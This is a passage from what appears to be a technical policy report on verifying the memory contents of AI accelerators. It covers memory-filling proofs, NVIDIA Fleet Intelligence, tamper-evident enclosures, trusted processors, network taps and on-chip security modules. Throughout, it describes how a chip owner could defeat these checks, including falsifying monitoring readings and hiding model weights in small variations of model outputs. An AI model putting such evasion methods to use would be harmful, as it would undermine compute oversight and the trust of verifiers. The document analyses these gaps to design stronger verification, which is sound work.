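The verifier could also fill the chip's memory to leave no room for forbidden weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the verifier sends it 78 gigabytes of random data, which can't be compressed, at most 2 gigabytes remain for anything else, so a 40-gigabyte weight shard can't fit.

To check that the data is still there, the verifier sends a new random number and asks for a hash of that number together with all the data. The GPU can't have calculated this hash earlier, so it needs the full 78 gigabytes when the number arrives. The check relies on the size of the memory and doesn't need a secret in the chip.

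Sending the data to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would mean transferring 7.8 petabytes, which would take 72 days over a 10-gigabit connection. The verifier could instead send a short seed from which each GPU generates its own data. But then the prover could delete part of the data and regenerate it when asked, so the data must be slow to generate and the deadline for answering must be short.

For example, the data might consist of 78,000 one-megabyte blocks. Each takes a tenth of a second to generate, and the GPU must return any block the verifier picks within ten milliseconds. If the prover has deleted a share x of the blocks, it passes n random requests with probability (1 − x)^n.

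| Space the prover has freed | Chance of passing 100 requests | Chance of passing 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 gigabytes (10%) | about 1 in 38,000 | practically zero |
| 0.78 gigabytes (1%) | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |

These figures assume that the GPU can't get a missing block from somewhere else, but in an ordinary server it can. One megabyte takes about 16 microseconds to arrive from the host's memory, and a fast disk could also deliver it well within ten milliseconds. The verifier would have to fill or disconnect every memory and disk that the GPU could fetch a block from before the deadline. Even then, the prover could keep its forbidden weights on a disk elsewhere and load them again after the test.

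Filling the memory also leaves the chip no room to work. The method could still help to check inference, where the verifier knows what most of the memory should contain. If a GPU holds a 50-gigabyte shard of an approved model, the verifier could have it finish its current requests and fill the remaining 30 gigabytes with random data. A correct hash of the whole memory would then show that it contained the approved shard and had no room for another model. This is probably the closest thing to a memory report for an accelerator with no security features.

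This doesn't work in the same way for training, because only the prover knows the new weights. The prover could present numbers it can regenerate instantly as the weights, and use the memory they would occupy for something else.

### Fleet Intelligence

The closest tool in use today is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service that data center owners use to monitor their GPUs. It reports each GPU's identity, health and location, but not what is in its memory.

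The owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects data such as power draw, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is, and sends it to a service that NVIDIA runs. It can't change the server's settings, and its code is public so that owners can check what it collects. The service also shows how much of a GPU's memory is in use, for instance 70 gigabytes, but not whether that memory holds an approved model or a forbidden one.

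The agent also requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. NVIDIA's attestation service compares them with the approved values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the owner asks.

Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can produce these signed measurements for Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA's installation guide for the agent, *RPM Installation*, specifies that this attestation applies to systems not in confidential mode. That removes an obstacle to memory reporting, because a verifier could ask for attestation on Blackwell without making the owner turn on confidential mode and lose speed. The agent also runs on Hopper GPUs, but without attestation. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added the A100, which the service had previously rejected.

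Version 1.5 lets an owner request a PDF of its inventory, digitally signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that the list came from NVIDIA's service and hasn't been edited since, but it can't show that the owner installed the agent on every server. The release notes mention a bug, now fixed, that gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number in the inventory. A verifier would be safer using a count based on the GPUs' secret keys.

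Most of the data is only as reliable as the owner's server. NVIDIA doesn't describe the GPU signing readings such as power and temperature. An owner with full control of the server could alter the public agent to send false readings, or uninstall it with a single command.

TRT World reported before the launch that NVIDIA's software would estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with the company's servers. The service was voluntary at first, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. The article also reports that NVIDIA began to put pressure on cloud companies in Southeast Asia by requiring them to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

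On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use the service. Its stated aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers some of these companies, and that the service will verify which chips they have and where they are for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has not said how it will enforce the rules or what the penalties will be.

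The requirement, like the proposed US Chip Security Act, is mainly about where exported chips are. But NVIDIA can now collect signed statements from large numbers of GPUs, and has shown that it can make monitoring a condition of doing business. If snapshot firmware existed, the agent could deliver the reports, and NVIDIA could require customers to install the firmware before selling them more chips. This would put little pressure on an owner that already had all the chips it needed.

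### How much of the installed stock could these methods reach?

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The covered GPUs would make up about 0.5% of that total if they were all H100s, or about 1.3% if they were all Blackwell GPUs, which are each about two and a half times as fast. Chip sales during 2026 make the true share smaller.

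The other methods could in theory cover far more chips. About two-thirds of the computing power in Epoch AI's total was sold in 2025, when Blackwell was NVIDIA's main product, so the chips with the best security features probably make up a large part of the stock. The shares below assume that Blackwell accounts for about 40% of the total, Hopper for 20%, and the A100 and older NVIDIA chips for a few percent, with the rest coming from Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others. They are rough guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a third.

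| Method | Chips it might cover | Rough share of the world's AI compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot firmware with attestation in normal use | Blackwell | 40% | Depends on NVIDIA and adds no physical protection |
| Snapshot firmware with attestation in confidential mode | Hopper | 20% | Owners would have to keep a slower mode on |
| Binding to a host CPU | Accelerators in servers whose CPU can attest | Perhaps half | Cheap attacks on the CPU |
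| Timing checks | NVIDIA GPUs, and others if someone writes a program for them | 60% or more | The prover gets a warning, and a faster chip can answer |
| Filling the memory | Nearly all | Over 90% | Covers a single moment, and interrupts the chip's work |

Of these methods, only snapshot firmware could report at random moments without relying on the host CPU. Google and Amazon could write similar firmware for their own accelerators, which would increase the share of AI chips the method covers, but they would then be signing the firmware that monitors them.

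The shares also don't show whether the owners would cooperate. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of accelerators had already been sold, and that many lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade or even find. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. That has largely happened with the A100, but a Blackwell GPU smuggled to an unknown buyer is just as hard to find as an old chip.

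A year later, Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more hopeful. In November 2024, they estimated that weight snapshots would take one to five years to develop. The first of those years has passed, apparently without any chipmaker announcing firmware for them. They also thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG, which adds a secure processor to each AI chip, in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Their view is compatible with Shavit's, because Shavit was asking which chips a verifier could reach, while they were estimating how long the engineering would take.

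Even if only a small share of chips went unmonitored, they could be enough for a large training run. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 193,000 H100s, roughly 1% of the world's stock, for 30 days. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $5.8 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, but few would receive a firmware update because their owners have good reason not to install it.

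## Can hardware added around existing chips supply what they lack?

A verifier could fit extra hardware to existing servers without waiting for NVIDIA to write snapshot firmware. Researchers have proposed three main additions: a tamper-protected enclosure, a separate trusted processor that handles the chip's traffic, and taps that record samples of the data on network cables. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think separate devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, because some would work even with accelerators whose own security is weak.

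All three would be outside the accelerator's package, while the HBM is inside it. An outside device can monitor data going in and out, or request a copy of the HBM's contents from the accelerator, but it can't inspect the memory directly.

### A sealed case around the server

An enclosure would help memory reporting by supplying the physical protection that current GPUs lack. It can show whether anyone has opened it, but it collects no information about the work the chips inside are doing.

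For existing hardware, the enclosure would probably go around a whole server, since a case for a single chip has to fit closely around the chip and its cooling. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that larger enclosures would be quicker to design, and describes a guarded data center as the extreme case. Some ways of disabling a chip after a break-in would also work on existing hardware, such as using a large capacitor to apply a destructive voltage to the chip. Each enclosure could send a regular "all OK" signal, so the verifier would know to investigate any that stopped.

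Anti-tamper radio could guard the openings for air and cables, where a wire mesh leaves gaps. A transmitter inside the case sends out radio waves and a receiver measures their reflections, which change if a probe is pushed through a vent. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure to learn how the sensor would react. It proposes adding a surface that randomly changes how it reflects the waves, which makes the correct signal hard to predict.

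The owner can load altered software through the network cable without opening the case. To prevent this, the verifier also needs a device that controls what comes through the cable.

### A trusted processor between the chip and the network

The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG designs could supply what existing chips lack. In one version, called the interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor. For existing servers, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours building the interlock into the network card, which owners can already replace. The card would have its own key, firmware and storage, so it could keep a signed, numbered record even if the accelerator had no security features.

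It might also be able to take snapshots. NVIDIA already lets other devices read its GPUs' memory directly over PCIe. The card could pick a random moment, read the HBM, and hash and sign the contents. But there are three problems:

- NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks these reads, so the owner would have to leave it off or NVIDIA would have to change it.
- The data passes through several components on its way to the card, and a skilled prover might substitute false contents. An enclosure would make this harder to do physically, but the prover might still do it with altered software.
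- The card can't freeze the accelerator. Reading 288 gigabytes, the memory of one B300, takes 4.5 seconds at 64 gigabytes a second, and the weights could change in that time. The card could stall a large training run by holding back data from other servers, but a program that needed only one server would keep running.

The processor could check the chip's arithmetic to catch false contents. The server would declare each operation as it happened, such as multiplying two matrices and storing the result at a certain address. The processor would then recalculate a few numbers chosen at random from the result.

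Suppose each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns. The full product contains about 67 million numbers and takes about 550 billion multiplications to compute, but recalculating one number takes only 8,192. If the chip had done some other calculation, almost every number would be wrong and a single check would probably reveal it. If only 1% were wrong, the chance that 100 checks would find an error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

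A prover that controlled the replies could cheat by calculating only the numbers the processor asked for. To prevent this, the processor would need a hash of the whole result before choosing what to check, but hashing the result of every operation would slow the chip down. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves open how hard it would be to fake a complete and consistent set of readings.

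### Taps on the cables inside a cluster

Baker and colleagues propose devices that log a random sample of the data that servers, or possibly individual accelerators, send each other. In outline, the check would work like this:

1. The tap records traffic at random moments.
2. The prover declares which job was running and supplies the program, weights and data.
3. A trusted cluster reruns the part of the job that should have produced the sampled traffic.
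4. If the results don't match, the prover has to explain the difference.

Baker and colleagues list this analysis as an unsolved problem, because the verifier has to show that the cluster ran only the declared job.

The fastest links are also the hardest to tap. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink traffic runs across circuit boards, so there is no cable to attach a tap to. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's newest racks also encrypt the traffic on every connection. The verifier could use data recorded by a tap there only if the prover later supplied the keys.

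### When traffic reveals what was in memory

A verifier can sometimes work out the weights from the traffic. In the simplest form of training, each update follows the formula

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

where the gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. When several servers train copies of the same model on different data, they have to exchange and average their gradients at every update. A verifier that knew the starting weights and step size, and logged every averaged gradient, could calculate the weights at any later moment without reading the memory. With only a sample, the prover would have to supply the missing updates, and the verifier would rerun the ones the tap had recorded.

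Other kinds of work reveal less:

| Work on the server | Data on the tapped cables | What the verifier can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the weights split across servers | Weights, gradients or intermediate results, depending on how the program splits the model | Some of the weights directly, others by rerunning the job |
| Training with a full copy of the model on each server | Gradients | The weights, if it knows the starting point and can fill the gaps |
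| Inference on one server | Prompts and answers | Which model probably produced the answers |
| Any job that stays within one server | Little or nothing | Almost nothing |

Even a perfect match shows only that the server held what it needed for the declared job. Eight B300s together have 2.3 terabytes of HBM. If they serve an 800-gigabyte model, 1.5 terabytes remain for users' conversations and perhaps for a second, secret model. A snapshot of the whole memory would include the second model, but a tap might never pick up any sign of it.

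One server can't do much secret training, though. If each GPU is two and a half times as fast as an H100, eight of them would need about 790 years to train a model the size of Grok 4. To finish sooner, a prover has to combine thousands of servers, which have to exchange data over the network. Fine-tuning is easier to hide, since one server could do a job of 10^22 operations in about six days.

Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler approach of using devices on these cables to limit how much data can pass through. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and each token took 200 bytes to send, the group would need about 0.4 gigabits a second, which a one-gigabit connection could carry. Sending the gradients of a 400-billion-weight model over the same connection,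 at two bytes per weight, would take 1.8 hours per update, or two years for 10,000 updates.

The limit would make large training runs impractical, and no one would need to examine the data. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which Scher and Thiergart see as a central difficulty for verification. The limit would also prevent honest owners from training at large scale, so it suits only chips that the owner has declared for inference.

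### A tap at the edge of the data center

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving the data center and send only the hashes to the verifier. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and give each side its own copy, so the two sides don't have to trust a shared processor. The prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the prover hasn't altered them.

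The device also has to stop the prover from hiding a stolen or secret model in ordinary traffic. It overwrites adjustable fields in the data packets with random numbers that both sides help generate, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry a message.

The AI model's own answers can still carry hidden messages. A verifier that reruns the model has to tolerate small differences caused by hardware noise, and the prover can encode data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer on every rerun would prevent most of this leakage.

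An edge tap tells the verifier less about memory than taps between servers, because it misses all the traffic within the cluster.

### Power and other sensors

Baker and colleagues also propose sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. These readings can help distinguish training from inference, but here the verifier would mainly use the cluster's power draw to estimate how much computing it did, then compare that total with the jobs the prover declared.

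The accuracy of that estimate determines how much computation a prover could hide. If a cluster has 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and the estimate could be wrong by 10%, the prover could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs. In a month at full speed, they would perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the EU AI Act's threshold, though only about an eighth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

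According to Baker and colleagues, predicting a job's power use and efficiency is an open problem. A prover could also declare an inefficient version of a job, run a faster version, and use the saved time for something else.

### Which requirements each addition would meet

| Requirement | Enclosure | Trusted processor | Network tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identifies the case, if it has its own key | Identifies itself, and the accelerator only if both are in one sealed case | Identifies the tap and its cable |
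| Firmware control | No | Controls its own firmware, and might block unapproved accelerator firmware | Controls only its own firmware |
| Attestation | Can show that the case is intact | Covers its own firmware | Covers its own firmware |
| Memory access | No | Partial, since the accelerator could give false answers | Only by inference |
| Unpredictable timing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protected record | Only protects records stored inside | Yes | Yes |
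| Completeness | Shows that registered chips are still inside | Covers the links it controls | Covers the cables with taps |
| Physical protection | Yes | Needs an enclosure | Needs its own enclosure |

Sensors mainly help with completeness, because they can show that a server is busy when the prover has declared no work for it.

An enclosure and a trusted processor would work best together. The enclosure would prevent the owner from bypassing the processor, which would control what entered the enclosure. In theory, the pair could meet every requirement except full memory access. Snapshot firmware from NVIDIA could provide that access on an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. On an A100 or another accelerator with weaker security, the pair would have to rely on memory reads that the prover might falsify.

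### Fitting the hardware to an eight-GPU server

Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes a server with eight B300 GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. The air-cooled version is eight rack units tall (about 36 centimetres), and the liquid-cooled version is half that height.

**Heat.** A B200 GPU produces roughly 1,200 watts of heat, and eight produce about 9.6 kilowatts. Removing this heat with air that warms by 15 °C takes about half a cubic metre of air per second, so much of the front and back of the case has to be open. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests filling such openings with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks a straight path for tools.

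Liquid cooling makes the case easier to seal. About 14 litres of water a minute, warming by 10 °C, would carry away the same heat through one inlet and one outlet. The liquid could also stay inside the case and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

**Repairs.** From Meta's records of training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. An eight-GPU server would have one about every 260 days, and a cluster of 12,500 such servers would have 48 a day. Restarting the server or its software may fix many of these failures. If one in ten required opening the server's case, technicians would still open about 1,750 cases a year, and inspectors would have to check each one.

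The designer could reduce this number by putting fans and power supplies outside the case and sealing spare GPUs inside. In a rack of 72 GPUs, four spares would last about three years if one failure in ten permanently disabled a GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that spares are easier to use in racks where every GPU connects to central switches than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

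The GPUs exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second each over NVLink, but this traffic would stay inside the case. If each GPU also has an 800-gigabit-per-second network link, the trusted processor would have to handle up to 800 gigabytes a second in each direction. Recording all the outgoing traffic at that rate would take 69 petabytes of storage a day, while recording a sample of one part in 10,000 would take about 7 terabytes.

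If each GPU had its own case instead, the NVLink traffic would need encryption. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that this would take about 3% of an H100's computing power.

**Cost.** Nobody has published a price for the complete system. The same paper suggests that owners would accept paying roughly 1–2% more per server normally, 5% more if regulations required it, and 20% more with strong political support. For a $500,000 server, that would be $5,000–10,000, $25,000 and $100,000. Developing the system might cost $10 million to $100 million, or $800 to $8,000 per server if the full cost were spread over one cluster of 12,500 servers.

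### Would the added hardware slow the work down?

A passive tap adds almost no delay, because it only copies the light in a fibre. A trusted processor on the data path, however, could slow every exchange. Ansari found nothing published on how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

The device at the edge of the data center would hold packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds to disguise their timing. A person using a chatbot would barely notice, but the same delay between servers could severely slow a training run that exchanges data many times a second.

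False alarms would matter more than these delays if the enclosure destroyed the chips inside, because the owner could then lose eight GPUs to one faulty sensor.

### Could the device spy on the owner?

A device that reads traffic between servers might see a company's model weights and its customers' data. A hidden radio or secret function in the device could send both to the verifier. A processor that controls the traffic could also shut the cluster down during a political dispute.

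Baker and colleagues suggest several precautions, which they expect to be challenging in practice:

- The two sides would agree on one simple, public design and use the same device in both countries.
- The prover would scan the devices for additions, take a random sample apart, and watch their manufacture and assembly.
- The prover would physically limit what the devices could send out.
- The verifier would put the devices in tamper-evident cases and regularly inspect a random sample.

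Using trusted processors from several manufacturers would be another safeguard. With three processors running the same checks, the system could follow the majority if one disagreed. But each additional manufacturer gives someone another chance to sabotage a device, and one bad processor could cause trouble if it could stop the chip.

Passive taps are probably the easiest for rival states to accept, because they can't stop the cluster and the prover can observe what they send. But they give weaker evidence about what was in memory.

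### What people have built and tested

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a well-organised effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It required that even highly sophisticated tampering leave the chip permanently unusable.

Public evidence since then covers only parts of such a system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. One team claims, in its entry in the directory of PL Network, a technology network, to have demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), a speaker presented research into using commercially available products to destroy a GPU when a sensor detects tampering. That research covers only the response to an attack, which is useful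 only if the sensor detects the attack.

TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, is working on the detection problem. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips and protects on-chip governance features. The company was hiring engineers to design sensor layers and conductive traces. It has apparently not published independent test results, so a verifier can't yet tell whether the enclosure would stop a well-equipped laboratory.

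Sealed servers exist outside AI. HashiCorp, a software company, lists Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. This suggests that a strong enclosure can be as large as a server, though it doesn't show that the same enclosure could handle 9.6 kilowatts of heat from eight GPUs.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their network device, but they expect a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration version. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, and a single 800-gigabit link is about 20,000 times faster. Other researchers have built similar packet-cleaning equipment for 100-gigabit links, so the speed needed at the edge of a data center looks attainable.

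### What experts expect

People interviewed by Baker and colleagues gave reasons both for and against separate hardware. Several security experts favoured dedicated security components because they are simpler to protect than general-purpose ones. One said it was "very difficult" to persuade chipmakers to give up performance for security. A separate device might not require that sacrifice. But another said that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. A trusted processor would be a device of this kind, and its owner would have both physical access to it and a motive to break it.

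*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is similarly cautious and says that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. But it argues that a cheating state would have to do so on many devices without leaving evidence. The strength of that argument depends on the cost of each attack, which the paper says is hard to estimate.

It sets out a development plan that adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. The largest parts are the trusted processor, at 12 to 44 person-years, and the system that records and checks each operation, at about 24. If the components fit easily into existing servers, they could be deployed within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chipmakers to include the features in new products.

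Ansari classes on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, estimating under two years for one version of FlexHEG.

Simple tamper evidence could come sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers would take two to ten person-years and produce usable results in one to three years. It recommends having outside attackers test them and planning for repairs from the start, so that an owner can't use maintenance as an excuse to open the case.

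## What would new chips need, and how soon could they matter?

A chipmaker could build memory reporting into its next accelerator and give the reporting circuit direct access to the HBM, which an add-on device lacks. The extra circuits would take up very little of the chip, but protecting them from the chip's owner would be harder. Once released, the new chips would need years to make up most of the world's computing power.

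### The security module proposed in 2024

The first worked-out proposal was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current operating licence. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

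Owners of existing GPUs may be able to remove a snapshot feature by going back to an older driver, but a chip with the CNAS module would not run the older version.

CNAS judged that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts and that physical security would be the main difficulty. It suggested starting with a simple licence check that exported chips could get through a firmware update. A later generation would show evidence of tampering, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Designers would then work towards tamper-proof chips, which would need fewer inspections.

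CNAS also suggested a financial incentive in which the US government would promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they built in the security features. Memory reporting would probably need a similar incentive.

Since 2024, researchers have designed stronger hardware, including the FlexHEG guarantee processor, while Congress has focused on tracking where chips are. No chipmaker appears to have announced an accelerator with a module that reports on its memory.

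### Adding a memory reader

The CNAS module mainly controls whether a chip may run. To report on memory, it would also need its own way to read the HBM. An accelerator accesses its HBM through memory controllers, the circuits that handle every read and write. The module would need a connection to each controller that the owner's software couldn't redirect, and it would have to be able to block all other writes while it was reading.

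The module should also have its own hashing circuits, so that it doesn't have to use the arithmetic units that run the owner's programs. A simple SHA-256 circuit can process about one gigabyte a second, so 100 of them would take 0.8 seconds to hash 80 gigabytes. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster that takes 10,000 snapshots a day, a training run would then lose about 9% of its time. With 1,000 circuits, it would lose about 0.9%. If each circuit used 100,000 transistors, 1,000 circuits would add about 0.1% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

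A hardware random source would choose when to take each snapshot. The module could draw 40 random bits every microsecond and take a snapshot whenever all 40 were zero, which would happen about every 13 days on average. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, cites a design that produces random bits with about 70 transistors. Petrie suggests combining the output of several such circuits, because an owner might try to bias one.

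The module would also need a log that survives a loss of power. Chips made with the most advanced processes generally can't include flash memory, but they can include antifuses, which are tiny connections that the chip can make but not undo. A chip that takes 180 snapshots in five years would need about 46,000 antifuses to store the hashes, plus some for a counter. Petrie warns that writing to antifuses requires a high voltage, and that an attacker may be able to disable an external supply of that voltage. The module should therefore confirm that each record has been written before it lets the owner's work resume.

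If the module detected tampering, it would erase its private key but keep the log. The module should also support more than one signature method because, as Ansari points out, if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

### What it costs to protect the memory itself

To stop a prover from swapping the HBM for a device that returns false data, the chip can encrypt everything it writes to memory and check everything it reads back.

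Accelerator designs commonly encrypt each block of data like this:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES_K(address, version)

AES is a standard encryption method, and K is a secret key inside the chip. The version number goes up each time the chip writes to that address. AES turns the address and version into a string of random-looking bits, called a pad. The symbol ⊕ means the chip flips each data bit where the pad has a 1.

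This is weak protection against a prover, who already knows the data. The prover could compare the data with the ciphertext to work out the pad, then use the pad to encrypt something else. The chip therefore also needs a message authentication code for each block, which it computes from the data, the address and the version number using a secret key. If the chip keeps track of the correct version numbers, it will also reject an old block sent again with its old code.

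These codes take up memory bandwidth. An 8-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to the traffic between the processor and its memory. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, reduce this by combining the codes for all the blocks in one layer of a neural network. The combined codes are small enough to keep on the processor itself. Their simulation of a server accelerator gave these results:

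| Scheme | Memory covered by each code | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Intel's SGX | 64 bytes | 22.0% |
| Based on Intel's SGX | 512 bytes | 8.5% |
| MGX, an earlier accelerator design | 64 bytes | 10.9% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.3% |
| SeDA | One layer of the network | under 1% |

The simulation used the specifications of Google's first TPU, with memory that supplied 20 gigabytes a second. An H100's HBM is about 170 times as fast, so its encryption circuits would have to process data much faster. Xuan and colleagues also tested only inference. In training, the weights change at every update, and the chip would have to recalculate their codes each time. The result suggests that memory protection needn't slow a chip much, but it doesn't show that the slowdown would stay below 1% in a large training run.

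SeDA can also produce a single code for all of a model's weights. This code resembles the hash in a memory report but couldn't replace it, because the verifier would need the chip's secret key to check the code.

### Thousands of small security blocks

If a chip relies on a single security module, a prover who glitches it or cuts the right wire leaves the rest of the chip unprotected. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator, so that the prover would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

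Each block would control a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. It would work as follows:

1. The block generates a fresh random number, and the owner passes it to whoever authorises use of the chip.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip starts to produce errors.

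A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker using a focused ion beam machine would have to make thousands of precise edits to every chip, and Petrie notes that the newest chips have wiring too fine for the most common of these machines. The blocks contain no secrets to steal, because they only need the authoriser's public key. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, though he would like the design to withstand states too.

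The design is an off-switch, and only part of its security carries over to memory reporting. A chip that signs reports must hold a private key, which reintroduces a secret that attackers could steal. Petrie suggests that the blocks could also keep a shared log, in which each block signs a record of the computations it allowed. But each block would monitor only a tiny part of the chip's work, and none could read the whole memory.

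The blocks could instead protect a central reporting module. If the authoriser renewed a chip's licences only after receiving its memory reports, a prover who disabled the module would soon have a useless chip. Licensing wouldn't help if the prover stole the module's key and sent false reports. This scheme would also give the authoriser power to shut down the owner's chips.

Ansari notes that the blocks are spread over the whole chip, so no single barrier protects them, and that a separate guarantee processor is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure. He suggests using guarantee processors for international verification, and adapting the performance counters in existing chips for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

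### How long would development take?

Ansari estimates that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, which would then take about 4 more years to become widespread. Both figures come from the 2024 work on on-chip governance. If serious work began in January 2027, the first chips would appear between mid-2028 and the start of 2031 and become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

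The shorter estimate looks optimistic for memory reporting. CNAS estimated the time needed to secure its module, which doesn't take snapshots of the HBM. NVIDIA has also tended to introduce a new generation of data center GPUs about every two years, so a feature that missed one design deadline might have to wait for the next one.

Delay could also make hardware rules harder to put in place. Ansari argues that such rules are practical partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. If more countries learn to make them, a verifier will have to persuade more chipmakers to include the module. Ansari thinks this opportunity could disappear in about the time that development and deployment would take.

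CNAS therefore recommended installing the hardware early, even if nobody used it at first. Governments could then switch on reporting soon after they reached an agreement.

### How fast would the new chips take over?

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that new chips could soon outnumber old ones. Suppose the stock doubles every d months, and a fraction a of all new computing power has the reporting feature. After t months of sales, the share of the world's computing power that can report is

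share = a × (1 − 2^(−t/d))

The formula leaves out chips that owners scrap. It also assumes that every chipmaker included in *a* adds the feature to its whole product range at once.

Epoch AI estimates that computing power reached 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about three times the figure a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of under eight months. Petrie cites a slower estimate by Emberson and Owen, that the computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every 10 months. The table uses doubling times of 10 months for fast growth and 24 months for slow growth. It also includes a case in which only NVIDIA adds the feature and makes 60% of new computing power. The 60% is a rough guess.

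| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new chips, fast growth | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| NVIDIA's chips only, fast growth | 34% | 49% | 58% |
| All new chips, slow growth | 29% | 50% | 75% |

Four years is therefore a reasonable allowance for wide deployment if all the chipmakers take part. If only NVIDIA does, the new chips' share can never exceed 60%.

A high share can still leave a great deal of unmonitored computing power. If the stock kept doubling every 10 months, it would reach the equivalent of 160 million H100s by mid-2028. None of those chips could report, and together they could carry out about 830 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. By the start of 2031, the stock would equal 1.28 billion H100s, enough for about 6,600 such runs. Shortages of electricity or factory capacity may well slow this growth, but the verifier would still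 face far more old chips if development took four years instead of 18 months.

Old chips eventually fail or become too expensive to operate, and newer forbidden runs may need more computing power than old chips can easily supply. Until then, the verifier would have to track and inspect the old chips, or the agreement would have to require owners to scrap them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

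No US law requires chips to report on their memory. The closest bill in Congress, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), is about location. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would bar companies from exporting advanced AI chips that lack a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

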